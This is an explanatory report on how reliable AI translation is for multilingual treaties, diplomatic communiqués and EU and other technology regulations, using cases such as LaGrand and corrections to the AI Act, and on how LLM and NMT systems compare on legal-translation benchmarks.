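# How reliable AI translation is for treaties, diplomatic texts and regulations on high-stakes technology

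## How treaties and regulations are written in several languages, and how AI translates them

Machine translation uses a computer program to convert text from one language into another. Today's programs are neural networks, mathematical models that learn from very large numbers of examples. Diplomats, regulators and analysts use them to read, draft and compare treaties, political pledges and rules on technologies such as artificial intelligence. A single mistranslated word can change what these texts require. If a translation turns "shall notify" into "should notify", a duty becomes advice, and the sentence still reads well. The harm from such an error depends partly on the text's legal standing, which varies between language versions. The likelihood of the error and how easy it is to notice depend on how the program produces its translation.

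### Language versions and their legal force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the basic rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, so a summit pledge that states do not mean to be legally binding is not a treaty. A treaty can have several authentic texts, which are versions with legal force in their own right. The United Nations Treaty Series entry for the *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* (1969) lists five for the Convention itself, in English, French, Chinese, Russian and Spanish.

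Other versions have less standing. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Convention, distinguished two kinds in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966): an "official text", which the negotiating states signed but did not accept as authoritative, and an "official translation", prepared by the parties, a single government or an international organisation. The peace treaty with Italy after the Second World War had authentic texts in French, English and Russian, but the Italian text was only official, so Italian civil servants had to read a foreign-language text to know exactly what Italy had agreed to.

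The label "official text" is a poor guide to a text's legal status because usage varies. The 1989 treaty on the protection of integrated circuits has six equally authentic texts. Under its final clause, which the legal database IPPT reproduces as *Article 18*, the director general of the responsible organisation also establishes "official texts" in other languages after consulting the governments concerned, but these are later translations. A treaty's final clauses are therefore the first thing to read, because they usually state which languages are authentic.

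A working translation is a version made for reading or analysis, with no legal force. The output of a translation program belongs in this category, however good it is, because only the agreement of the parties can make a text authentic. Many authentic texts began as translations. *Preparation of Multilingual Treaties* (United Nations, 1966) describes how this worked for the UN Charter in 1945. Delegates drafted in English and French, and the Secretariat translated the text into Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The procedure then called for a panel for each of those three languages to review the drafts, and for a final joint meeting at which someone read the text out in English while each language group checked its own version. The states signed all five versions as a single instrument. Nothing in that history would prevent parties from adopting a machine's draft as an authentic text, but the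 draft would need the same checks at least as much.

### Article 33 of the Vienna Convention

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs the interpretation of treaties with more than one language version. *Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties* (Hansen-Lohrey, 2025) notes that the Convention's rules on interpretation reflect customary international law. They therefore bind even states that never ratified the Convention, such as the United States.

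**Paragraph 1** gives equal authority to every language in which the parties authenticated the treaty, unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one text prevails when the texts diverge. Such priority clauses are common. States sign the convention on new plant varieties in English, French and German, and the French text prevails if there is a discrepancy (IPPT, *Article 41*). A 1957 treaty between Japan and Ethiopia had Japanese, Amharic and French texts, and the French text prevailed, although French was neither party's language. The paragraph leaves open when a priority clause takes effect. A tribunal could turn to the prevailing text at the first small difference, or try to reconcile the texts and use the clause only if that fails. The International Law Commission found that tribunals had done both. It declined to choose because it thought the answer depended on what the parties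 to each treaty intended.

Under paragraph 2, a version in any other language counts as authentic only if the treaty says so or the parties agree. In 1897, for example, Britain and Ethiopia made a boundary treaty in English and Amharic, called both texts authentic, and then annexed a French translation that was to be authoritative in a dispute. The Commission considered adding a rule on the use of non-authentic versions but decided against it. It observed only that interpreters sometimes consult them for any light they may throw on the text, and a working translation can have no greater use in a legal argument.

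Under paragraph 3, interpreters start from the presumption that every authentic text says the same thing, so a lawyer can work from one language in ordinary cases. But the Commission itself remarked that few multilingual treaties longer than an article or two are free of discrepancies, which it attributed to differences between languages, incomplete agreement among the negotiators and lack of time. Some scholars conclude that an interpreter must always compare the texts, while others think comparison is necessary only when one text is unclear. Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, regards the whole article as a "mere veneer of certainty". Hansen-Lohrey takes a middle position, recommending that interpreters routinely consult two or three texts, and all of them where a term is vague, a difference is already known, or a state's obligation depends on the wording.

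Paragraph 4 applies when a comparison reveals a difference and no text has priority. The interpreter first applies Articles 31 and 32, considering the plain meaning of the words in context, the purpose of the treaty and, as a supplement, materials such as the negotiating record. If the difference remains, the interpreter chooses whichever meaning "best reconciles the texts" in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The 1966 draft required a meaning that reconciles the texts "as far as possible". The final wording drops that qualification and adds the treaty's object and purpose as the standard, but neither the article nor the few cases on it contain detailed guidance on how to reconcile two texts.

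A reader who knows one of a treaty's authentic languages does not need a machine translation of the treaty and should not use one. A machine translation of, say, the English text is evidence of what that text means. Under paragraph 3, the treaty is presumed to mean the same thing, but it may not. Translation programs are more useful for comparing the authentic texts, because they give a lawyer who can't read Arabic or Russian a first look at whether those texts differ from the English at the point in dispute.

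### Rules of the European Union, China and the United States

The law of whoever issues a regulation determines which languages it is written in, and the European Union's rules differ from almost everyone else's. *Regulation No 1* (1958), in its current form, gives the Union 24 official languages and requires its institutions to draft and publish regulations in all of them. Every version has the same legal weight. The study *Multilingualism and Multijuralism* calls this the strong variety of multilingual law. In the weak variety, only one language is authentic and the other versions are official translations.

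Van der Jeught (2026), in *The Duty to Compare Language Versions of EU Law*, points out that in practice EU officials draft most regulations in English, and translators then produce the other versions under considerable time pressure. This process lets errors through. For example, a 2014 regulation on state aid barred aid to certain companies in financial difficulty but exempted small firms less than three years old. The Romanian version had "at least" instead of "less than", so it exempted the older firms and excluded the new ones. A regulation corrected the mistake in March 2021, more than six years later. By then Romania had paid small subsidies to two companies that were thirteen and eighteen years old, and it asked for the money back. In October 2025 the Court of Justice held that the correction applied retroactively, from the day the original regulation took effect, but that the companies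 could keep the money because the Romanian text had been clear and they had no reason to check the other versions.

A smaller problem is that the consolidated texts in the EU's own database, which merge a law with its later amendments, have no legal effect. They carry a notice that they are documentation tools and that the authentic versions are those in the Official Journal. The copy of Regulation No 1 has this notice. The distinction matters for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended in July 2026. A reader who wants the current law in one piece will probably use a consolidated text, and a translation program will treat it no differently from the authentic one.

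Foreigners usually read Chinese and American rules in working translations. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services are legally binding in Chinese, but most people outside China who discuss them have read an English version by a university project, a law firm, a volunteer or, now, a machine. American export controls on advanced chips are binding in English, and a company in Shenzhen or Seoul may well read them in translation. A Dutch importer who is unsure what an EU regulation means can compare the German and French versions, which are also authentic, but a reader of a translated Chinese or American rule can check it only against the original.

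### Terms of art, modal verbs and hedges

Three features of legal language cause much of the trouble in the rest of the subject.

A term of art is a word or phrase with a fixed meaning in a legal or technical field. Killman, in *Machine translation and legal terminology*, gives the example of "larceny" in American law. Spanish translators often render it as *hurto*, theft without force, but the equivalent in Spain is *robo* when the larceny involves breaking into a building or a vehicle. The right choice depends on the facts of the case, which may be several pages away from the word. Literal translations can also mislead. The 1969 African refugee convention protects people who flee events "seriously disturbing public order". Hansen-Lohrey explains that the French *ordre public* is a broader concept than "public order", and the Arabic *al-nizam al-'amm* is broader still, although the three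 expressions are literal translations of one another. Who counts as a refugee depends in part on which concept applies, but a dictionary would not reveal a problem with translating *ordre public* as "public order" here.

Modal verbs mark obligation or permission (deontic modality) or likelihood (epistemic modality). In "The Agency may request documents", *may* gives permission, while in "The system may cause harm" it expresses a possibility. Chinese normally uses *kěyǐ* for permission and *kěnéng* for possibility, so a translator into Chinese has to decide which one *may* means. A literal translation may also change the strength of a modal verb. An EU rule on keeping calves, which Van der Jeught sets out in four languages, has "must not cause injury" in English and *darf … nicht verletzen*, literally "may not injure", in German. Both are prohibitions, but a translator who follows the dictionary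 for *darf* may produce something weaker.

A hedge is a word or phrase that limits a claim or a commitment. The same calf rule requires a tether designed to avoid, "as far as possible", any risk of strangulation or injury. French has *dans la mesure du possible* and Dutch *voor zover mogelijk*, while German uses a single adverb, *möglichst*. If a translation omits that adverb, the farmer's qualified duty becomes absolute, and the sentence still looks complete. Diplomats also use vague wording on purpose. The United Nations' page *Translation* lists the "sometimes deliberately obscure or ambiguous wording" of diplomatic communications among the things its translators must convey.

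### How the programs translate

AI translation uses two kinds of system. Neural machine translation (NMT) systems are networks trained on sentences paired with their translations. Large language models (LLMs), such as GPT and Claude, are general text models that translate when instructed to. A product's name is no longer a reliable guide to its method, because DeepL and Google, whose services made NMT familiar, have both added LLMs to those services.

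Both kinds work by prediction. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. It then writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source text and the part of the translation it has already written, and picks one, usually the most probable or close to it. For a source text *x* and a translation made of tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

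P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y₁* | *x*) × P(*y₂* | *x*, *y₁*) × … × P(*yₙ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₙ₋₁*)

NMT systems and LLMs learn these probabilities from different training material. NMT systems train on parallel text, meaning documents and their translations aligned sentence by sentence. For example, the UN Office at Geneva publishes an aligned *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2023), with each English clause followed by its Chinese counterpart. In training, the network predicts the Chinese from the English, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings to make the published Chinese slightly more probable, repeating this over many millions of pairs. An LLM learns chiefly by predicting the next token in a huge amount of ordinary text, most of it in one language at a time, with translations scattered through it. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. It can translate because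 a translation is the most probable continuation after a request and a source text.

LLMs can also use more context than older NMT systems, which translated one sentence or short passage at a time. If Article 2 of a regulation defined "provider", that definition had no influence on how an older system translated the word in Article 17. An LLM can take in a whole regulation at once, with its annexes, an earlier treaty on the same subject and a glossary. In the larceny example, the facts that decide between *hurto* and *robo* would at least be in the input. The model may still not give them enough weight. In a long document, a definition two hundred paragraphs back is a small part of the text, and the word's everyday sense is far more frequent in the training data.

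LLM users can instruct the model to keep every modal verb at its original strength, translate a term in a particular way, or flag any phrase with two readings. These instructions make the requested output more likely, sometimes much more, but do not guarantee it. Some NMT services apply glossaries more strictly, forcing the listed equivalent into the output. The chosen word then appears every time, even where the source used the term in its ordinary sense, and occasionally with faulty grammar around it.

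### Why the output can be fluent and wrong

Training rewards probable translations, which are usually also correct, and this explains why the systems work so well. A probable translation can still be wrong where a word's legal effect matters, because the training penalty depends on how improbable the system rated each token of the reference translation, not on what the token does in law. If the probabilities are alike, training penalizes a system about as much for giving a higher probability to "should" where the reference has "shall" as for giving a higher probability to "big" where the reference has "large".

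The Chinese word *yīngdāng*, for example, marks an obligation in a statute, where translators normally write "shall" or "must". In everyday Chinese it is closer to "ought to". Suppose a program gives "shall" a probability of 0.5, "should" 0.35 and "must" 0.1. It may write "shall" in one article and, after a small change in the surrounding words, "should" in the next. Both sentences read cleanly, so the reader can't tell how close the choice was. The error is also hard to notice because each later token depends on the earlier ones. After writing "should", the program makes the rest of the sentence consistent with it, perhaps using "encourage" where "require" would have fitted "shall".

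Earlier machine translation often had broken grammar, which warned readers to be careful. Neural systems write mostly grammatical text, so that warning is largely gone. The Romanian state aid regulation shows that human translators also make errors that read fluently, and that these can survive years of use by lawyers and officials. But a human translator who is unsure can ask the drafter or leave a note. A program normally produces a finished sentence however uncertain it is, unless the user has asked it to report doubts, and even that report is a prediction.

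### Old documents in the training data

International organisations are among the largest sources of good parallel text. The UN has released a collection of its official records from 1990 to 2014 in six languages for research on machine translation, and the European Commission has released the translations of much of EU law. Developers of NMT have relied on both for years. These documents are also on the public web, where LLM developers gather training data.

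Killman attributes part of the progress in legal machine translation to how closely the training texts relate to the text being translated. Formulas on entry into force, amendment and authentic texts recur from treaty to treaty, and UN documents often belong to series in which terms must stay consistent, so a system that has learned the established equivalents will do better on a new document that reuses them. But a test on a document from the training data may show only that the system can reproduce a published translation. A system asked to translate Article 2 of the Vienna Convention into Chinese may return the published version nearly word for word, including literary particles that a modern Chinese drafter would avoid. An automatic metric, which compares the output with a human translation, would give it an excellent score. A ministry could learn very little from that score about how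 well the system would translate a new draft on AI incident reporting, with terms that have no settled Chinese equivalent yet.

Careful builders of test sets keep test texts out of the training data. The UN collection's official test sentences come from 2015 documents, which its training portion excludes. This works for a system trained only on the collection, but not for a recent LLM, because the 2015 documents have been online for over a decade and developers rarely disclose their training data. Only an unpublished text, or one published after the system's training data end, gives strong assurance that the system has not seen it. For a model whose data end before July 2026, the amendments to the AI Act would meet this condition, but the original 2024 Act would not.

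EU documents have two further weaknesses as test material. Most were first written in English, so a system tested on translating French or Polish into English is often turning a translation back into its original, which tends to be easier than translating a text first written in French or Polish. The published versions also contain mistakes. Van der Jeught cites research on the EU's consolidated texts in which 40% of those for directives and 36% of those for regulations concerned corrections, nearly always to particular language versions. Any collection of EU law built between 2014 and 2021 that included the state aid regulation paired the English "less than three years" with the Romanian for "at least three years", so a system tested on that clause would have lost marks for translating it correctly.

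## Which translation errors change a commitment

The Romanian version of the state aid regulation exempted the wrong companies, and Romania paid out subsidies because of it. An analyst who only wanted to know which EU regulations dealt with state aid could have read the same sentence without harm. So anyone who uses a translation first needs to decide what the text is for and what harm an error could do. Large translation services already do something similar. The European Commission's *Translation Quality Info Sheets for Contractors* (2017) sorts texts by purpose and sets quality requirements for each category. Its category for legal documents includes regulations, international agreements and the papers in state aid and antitrust cases, as well as recommendations and opinions, which are not binding.

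The expected harm from leaving a translation unchecked is roughly the chance of a serious error, times the chance that nobody notices it before acting on the text, times the damage that follows. The chance of a serious error grows with the length of the text. A commitment-changing error is one that alters who must do what, how strongly or under which conditions. If a program makes such an error in one clause out of a hundred, and the errors are independent, the chance that a regulation of a hundred clauses has none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That is acceptable for an analyst skimming fifty foreign regulations, but not for a ministry about to sign one of them.

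### A scale of severity

An invented rule can serve as an example: "Developers shall report a serious incident to the Authority within 72 hours." A mistranslation can damage it in four ways, listed in their usual order of seriousness, with the most serious first.

| Legal effect of the error | Mistranslation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation reversed, created or removed | "Developers need not report a serious incident to the Authority within 72 hours." | The duty disappears |
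| Strength changed | "Developers should report a serious incident to the Authority within 72 hours." | The duty becomes advice |
| Addressee, scope, condition, number or date changed | "Deployers shall report a serious incident to the Authority within 72 hours." | The duty falls on someone else |
| Readability harmed only | "Developers shall make report of a serious incident to the Authority inside 72 hours." | Nothing changes in law |

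Real errors of each kind are easy to find in the EU's corrections to its own laws. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the Council of the European Union circulated corrections to eleven of the 24 language versions of the AI Act. The Council did not explain how the errors arose, but people had approved all eleven texts, whatever tools the translators used.

The worst error was in the German version of the Act's definition of a "biometric categorisation system". The definition leaves out systems that are a minor part of another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The German version lacked the word *nicht* ("not"), so it covered only the systems it should have left out, as the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) shows. The Act's ban on certain systems of this type had applied since February 2025, but the Official Journal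 of the European Union did not print the correction, *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), until that October, almost fifteen months after it printed the Act. The corrected sentence is still slightly ambiguous, since a strict reader could apply *nicht* only to the first half of the exception. The Act also requires providers to have procedures for designing a high-risk system, but the Slovenian version omitted this duty and repeated the wording of the next clause, on development and quality control, in its place.

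A translation error can change the strength of a commitment without involving a modal verb. One annex to the EU's product safety rules lists cases in which the law presumes that a product poses a serious risk. The German version used *gelten als* ("count as") until the Official Journal's *Berichtigung der Delegierten Verordnung (EU) 2024/3173* (2025) replaced it with a verb meaning "presume". German lawyers normally treat *gelten als* as conclusive, while a presumption can be rebutted with evidence, so the faulty version was stricter than the law. Negotiators pay close attention to such differences, for example when they changed one "shall" to "should" in the Paris Agreement on climate change.

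Errors about who a rule binds and what it covers are the most varied. The Czech version of the AI Act required users of high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs, and the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) moved this duty back to the providers. The Swedish definition of a provider included anyone who "has" an AI system and markets it under their own name, which looks like a misreading of the English "has an AI system … developed". The Hungarian version defined a "serious incident" as a serious *unexpected* event, so a company that had foreseen a failure might have argued that it had nothing to report. The Council replaced the whole article on incident reporting to fix this. The French version of the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, applied a reporting duty to older products put on the market "on" 11 December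 2027. The Official Journal's *Rectificatif au règlement (UE) 2024/2847* (2025) changed this to "before".

The Official Journal's *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2847* (2026), a correction to the German version of the same act, mostly fixes errors that harm only readability. It removes a doubled *die*, corrects a misspelling, and supplies a missing verb in a sentence on what the EU's cybersecurity agency may do with reports. It also deletes a word from the phrase *Sicherheit oder Sicherheit*, presumably a translation of "security or safety", since German, like Chinese, has one ordinary word for both. A German reader would notice all of these errors immediately, but the sentence without *nicht* was grammatical, so a reader had no such sign that something was wrong.

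The order of the scale is only a guide, because an error's importance depends on its legal effect, not its grammatical form. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Slovak and Swedish corrections to this clause leave every word unchanged, so the Council was evidently correcting how the number was printed. If the exponent is printed as ordinary digits, the threshold becomes 1,025 operations and the presumption covers practically every model in existence, so an error in a number creates an obligation. Copying a clause from a PDF as plain text can cause the same error before translation begins. Conversely, a reversed sentence can matter less than it appears to. Another of the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) shows that the Dutch version of the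 Act's introductory notes counted online spaces as public spaces "because they are not physical spaces". The notes help to interpret the Act but impose no duties. The reason given also contradicts the rest of the sentence, so an attentive reader would have suspected a missing "not".

### "Ought to be taken" and *doivent être prises*

The best-known case about the strength of a verb concerned Walter LaGrand, a German national on death row in Arizona. The local authorities had not told him in time that he could contact his consulate, as a treaty required. Just before the execution date, Germany brought the case to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. On 3 March 1999 the Court ordered provisional measures, interim steps to protect the parties' rights until its judgment. According to the order, the United States "should take all measures at its disposal"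 to prevent the execution in the meantime. The State Department passed the order to Arizona's governor without comment, and the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the US Supreme Court, told that court that such orders are not binding. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day.

Whether the order was binding depended on Article 41 of the Court's Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers. The French and English texts are equally authentic. The French text lets the Court "indicate" (*indiquer*) measures that *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The English text has "ought to be taken", and its second paragraph calls them "the measures suggested". The United States relied on the English, arguing that drafters who wanted binding orders would have used words such as "order" and "must". The International Court of Justice (2001) noted that French was the original language in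 1920, so "ought" might mean "must", but did not rest its decision on this. Neither the Statute nor the UN Charter has a rule for resolving differences between language versions, so the Court applied Article 33(4) of the Vienna Convention, as customary law, and looked to the purpose of the Statute.

The Court reasoned that its Statute is meant to let it settle disputes by binding decisions. Article 41 keeps a party from defeating such a decision in advance by destroying the rights at stake. A power to protect those rights would be of little use if the parties were free to ignore it, so provisional measures must be binding. The Court added that international tribunals had long accepted that the parties to a case must not aggravate the dispute.

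The Court then turned to the drafting history, although it did not think this necessary. In 1920 the Brazilian jurist Raul Fernandes had proposed that the Court be able to *ordonner* ("order") measures. A drafting committee preferred *indiquer*, and the English draft used "suggest". Fernandes tried again later, but a sub-committee kept *indiquer*, and its chairman observed that the Court had no means to execute its decisions. The sub-committee changed "suggest" to "indicate" and "should" to "ought to" to bring the English closer to the French, but it left "measures suggested" in the second paragraph, where the phrase remains. In the Court's view, an order can be binding even if the Court has no means to enforce it.

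This is the weakest part of the reasoning, since the drafters could equally have twice rejected "order" because they did not want binding orders. It is also unclear how much the French text contributed, because the argument from purpose would work nearly as well on the English text alone. But *doivent* at least made it hard to argue that the Statute's plain words ruled out binding measures. Neither the Court nor its predecessor had ruled on the question before, so the difference between the two texts had gone unresolved for eighty years.

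The 1999 order used "should", and the United States argued that this was not the language of obligation. But the Court held that the order created a legal duty to take the steps available, though not to guarantee the result, and that the United States had breached it. The force of a modal verb thus depends partly on the instrument in which it appears. Translating "should" as "shall" in that order would have changed the wording, but would have come closer to its legal effect than reading "should" as advice.

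### "Acknowledges" and 承认

In December 1978 the United States and China issued a joint communiqué announcing that they would open diplomatic relations. In the English text, the US government "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The Chinese text uses 承认 (*chéngrèn*) for "acknowledges". The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 also had "acknowledges" in English, but its Chinese text used 认识到 (*rènshi dào*), which is closer to "is aware of". 承认 can mean "acknowledge" or "admit", but it is also the usual verb for recognising a government. The 1978 text also uses it in that sense, where the United States "recognizes" the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China.

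Washington says the sentence in the communiqué only takes note of a Chinese view. The Congressional Research Service describes the US government as acknowledging the position without endorsing it. In a 2007 text from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, a former official explained that the United States does not accept or embrace the claim. The Chinese version can mean that Washington accepts the position, and Beijing cites the communiqué as a US commitment to its one-China principle.

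The translation was not clearly a mistake. In *A translation problem in the Joint Communique*, a memo to the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Oksenberg (1979) conceded that some linguists would find 承认 stronger than the 1972 wording. But Britain had accepted 承认 for "acknowledge" in its own communiqué with China, and the English-Chinese dictionaries at the US mission in Beijing supported the choice. A reviewer who compared only the English and Chinese sentences would probably have passed the translation, because the change is visible only in comparison with the 1972 text. A program translating the Chinese sentence into English could also reasonably write "recognizes", which would lead an American reader to think Washington had committed itself to a position it has never taken.

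The difference got into the communiqué because the two governments negotiated in English and the White House did not see a Chinese text before the announcement. According to notes by State Department historians, Stapleton Roy, a diplomat at the Beijing mission, noticed the word late on 15 December in a copy received at the end of that day's meeting with the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping. The mission did not raise it with Washington. Chinese officials had given assurances that the choice of word had no significance, the talks were secret, and the announcement was imminent.

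The English and Chinese texts still differ because neither side has had much reason to change them. Oksenberg suggested replying to critics that both governments had worked from the English, that the United States had signed nothing and expressed its view in English, and that the British precedent made 承认 acceptable anyway. Brzezinski wrote "Yes" beside the plan. In February 1979 Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the Senate that Washington regarded the English text as binding. Beijing could rely equally on the Chinese text, since the communiqué has no clause giving either language priority. If either government had demanded new wording, it would have had to reopen the dispute over Taiwan that both had set aside to establish relations. The Congressional Research Service's later report *China/Taiwan* still calls the US policy "somewhat ambiguous and subject to different interpretations".

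### How much checking each use needs

The United States has a treaty procedure that would have alerted Washington to the change of verb. Before anyone signs an agreement with a foreign-language text, the U.S. Department of State requires a language officer to certify in writing that the two texts have the same meaning. In The Moscow Times' *The Art of Diplomatic Translation* (2011), a department official said that one or two linguists compare the two versions side by side. Most other uses don't justify that much checking. The table gives one way to match the effort to the use and the type of error.

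| Use of the text | Obligation reversed, created or removed | Strength changed | Addressee, scope, condition, number or date changed | Readability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic text | A linguist and a lawyer compare every clause in both languages before signature | The same, plus a comparison of each operative verb with earlier texts between the parties | The same, plus a separate pass over numbers, dates and cross-references | Correct everything |
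| Official translation | A second translator compares every clause | The second translator checks every operative verb | Check every definition, number and date | Correct whatever would hold up a reader |
| Negotiation aid | A speaker of the source language checks each clause before the delegation answers it | The same; ask the other side if two readings remain | Check the points under discussion | Ignore |
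| Monitoring | Check each rule that goes into a report, and a sample of those left out | Check before calling a rule binding or voluntary | Compare numbers and dates by program; check the addressee by hand | Ignore |
| First reading | No check until someone quotes the text or acts on it | The same | The same | Ignore |

An official translation needs nearly as much care as an authentic text because people who cannot read the original will rely on it. The United Nations expects its translators to know a document's political nuances and to convey its meaning completely. A translation used as a negotiation aid gets less checking, mainly because delegations often have only one night and can use that time better by checking a few clauses properly than by skimming all of them.

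If a translation turns a duty into advice, an analyst monitoring regulations may file the rule as voluntary, never look at it again, and so never find the error. This is why the table includes a check on a sample of the rules that analysts left out. A translation used only for a first reading needs no checking, but it needs a good deal if someone pastes a paragraph into a briefing and a minister quotes it. The row that applies is the one for the most demanding use of the text, and each new use requires a new check.

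### Repairing an error later

The law already has ways to deal with bad translations, so all this care is excessive for errors that someone notices early and nobody has yet acted on. The International Court of Justice reconciled two texts that had differed since 1920. The EU's courts compare language versions, and the Council can correct an error quickly once someone reports it. For the AI Act, it classed the faults as "obvious errors" and gave member states eight days to comment, or three for the Dutch and Slovenian errors. One error caught early, a French mistake in the Cyber Resilience Act, was corrected more than two years before the date it concerned.

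Correcting an error takes much longer when nobody notices it or when many language versions are wrong. The European Commission found errors in eighteen language versions of one technical banking regulation and had to adopt a second regulation to correct them. A correction may also come too late to help. By the time Germany won its case, LaGrand had been dead for more than two years. For the breach of the 1999 order, Germany had asked only for a finding that the United States broke the law. The Court said that if Germany had sought compensation, the Court would have taken into account that it was unsettled whether such orders were binding when the United States acted. Romania could not recover the money it had paid out under the faulty state aid rule.

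No forum can settle some differences between language versions, and the parties may prefer it that way. No court is going to rule on 承认, for example. The same would be true of a political pledge on AI safety that states never meant to be legally binding. Nobody could sue over it, and every government that accepted the text would have to agree to a correction.

Article 33 reconciles authentic texts with one another, so it doesn't help a reader misled by a working translation. If a ministry relies on a mistaken machine translation of another country's AI rules, the other country owes it nothing. This kind of error is the easiest to repair, because the original is usually online and a colleague who reads the language can settle the question in minutes. Whether anyone asks that colleague depends mostly on how much time there is between reading the text and acting on it. A company planning for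 a rule that takes effect in two years will probably find its mistake, but a duty officer probably won't if there is only an hour to decide whether a foreign government's notice of an AI incident asks for action or only offers information.

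## Choosing a system: how well AI translates legal text overall

A better system leaves fewer errors for checkers to find. Researchers have compared systems on laws, judgments, contracts, court pleadings and UN resolutions, and in most of these comparisons general LLMs did better than NMT engines. The margin varies with the language and the type of text, and on some texts a specialised system did nearly as well or better. Nearly all of this evidence is on models from 2025 or earlier. There are no known tests of the models on sale in December 2026 on legal or diplomatic text.

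### General LLMs and NMT engines

Switzerland publishes its federal laws in German, French and Italian, and some in Romansh and English, so it has many official translations to test against. Niklaus, Merane and colleagues (2025) built *SwiLTra-Bench* from more than 180,000 aligned passages from laws, headnotes (short summaries of the Federal Supreme Court's leading decisions) and the court's press releases. They tested general LLMs, models built only for translation, and small open models, some of which they trained further on the Swiss texts. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

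Most of the scores come from automatic metrics, but team members with degrees in Swiss law also scored a sample by hand. They rated the output of the best system of each kind from 0 to 100 for completeness and accuracy, comparing it with the official translation and deducting points under an agreed scheme. Two of them independently scored each of 200 translations.

| System | Kind | Year of release | Laws | Headnotes |
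|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General LLM | 2024 | 94.6 | 89.2 |
| o1 | General LLM that reasons before answering | 2024 | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open LLM with further training on Swiss legal texts | 2024 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| MADLAD-400-7B | Translation model | 2023 | 83.8 | 71.8 |

The standard errors are between one and three points, so the difference between o1 and Qwen on headnotes is too small to be meaningful. Claude's lead over the translation model is much larger, at 11 points on laws and 17 on headnotes. Niklaus and colleagues think laws are easier because their structure is clearer, while headnotes are longer and need more interpretation. If that is right, an NMT engine should trail a model like Claude by less on the articles of a regulation than on an explanatory memorandum or a diplomatic note, though the study did not test memoranda or notes.

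The paper's summary also says that specialised translation systems excel at laws, but this claim rests on automatic scores and is hard to reconcile with the table. When an LLM judge, a language model that grades translations, scored the whole test set, MADLAD came first on laws, though the scores were close. The lawyers ranked it last of the four. They saw far fewer passages, but they could recognise a legal error, so their ranking deserves more weight. Even the lawyers often disagreed with each other. Two of them gave the same score in almost half the cases but differed by 30 points or more in 8%, so an office that has one lawyer compare two systems on a few pages can easily pick the wrong one.

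Results were much closer in a test of English-to-Hindi translation. For WMT25, the 2025 round of an annual machine translation contest, Singh, Kumar and Ekbal (2025) prepared 5,000 sentences from legal documents, as described in *Evaluation of LLM for English to Hindi Legal Domain Machine Translation Systems*. They ranked the systems by automatic metrics, and two experts then rated the top 20 from 1 to 100 for accuracy and fluency. Among the 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.7, Claude 4 scored 82.0 and GPT-4.1 scored 80.7. NLLB, an NMT model that Meta released in 2022, scored 78.7, only two points behind GPT-4.1. Third place, with 81.7, went to an online service listed as ONLINE-B, which Singh and colleagues class among the non-LLM or hybrid systems. The contest hides the names of such services, so this result is of little use to a buyer.

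Three of the Hindi entries have identical scores on all six automatic metrics, so they were almost certainly the same text. The experts gave them 78.7, 78.3 and 77.7, which shows that scores can differ by a point with no difference in the translation. The seven systems between 80 and 82 are therefore practically tied. Near the top, only Gemini's lead looks real.

The newest comparison covers general rather than legal translation. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) asked contributors for examples that at least eight out of ten leading systems mistranslate, each with rules that describe the mistake. The collection has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, and the written ones average 19 words. On a selection of the hardest examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 37% to 44%, GPT-5.6 Sol 28% to 36%, and Google Translate 1% to 4%, depending on which LLM checked the rules.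 Because contributors were looking for failures, these rates don't show how often a system would fail on an ordinary regulation. But all three systems were tested on the same examples, and the two LLMs passed far more of them than Google Translate did.

The same experiment shows that LLMs can follow translation rules, an advantage that a plain comparison of output doesn't show. When the researchers put the human-written rules into the instructions, the LLMs' average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When the LLMs had to write their own rules first, it rose only to 13%. So an LLM can usually avoid a trap that the user names, but it rarely spots the trap unaided. NMT engines usually accept a glossary at most, so they can't use such a warning.

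### Systems trained for law or for one institution

Training a model on legal text has had mixed results. In the Swiss study, it helped small open models a great deal. After further training, the Qwen model in the table outperformed the translation model and roughly matched o1 on headnotes, though it still did worse than Claude.

In *Reasoning Before Translation*, An, Jungo and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on newer small models, using 18,100 passages from the same Swiss laws. This time, training on correct translations left the models about the same or slightly worse, perhaps because newer models have already learned most of what such training can teach. A different method, which rewards the model for output close to the official translation, raised the smallest model's score on the automatic metric COMET from 77.1 to 79.5 and that of the largest, Gemma 3 12B, from 82.5 to 83.1.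 OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 85.9. The paper appeared in July 2026, but its tests of the commercial models date from July 2025.

These differences are small, and a legal expert's scores for 240 of the translations correlated at only 0.24 with COMET. A half-point gap on that metric is no reason to choose one model over another.

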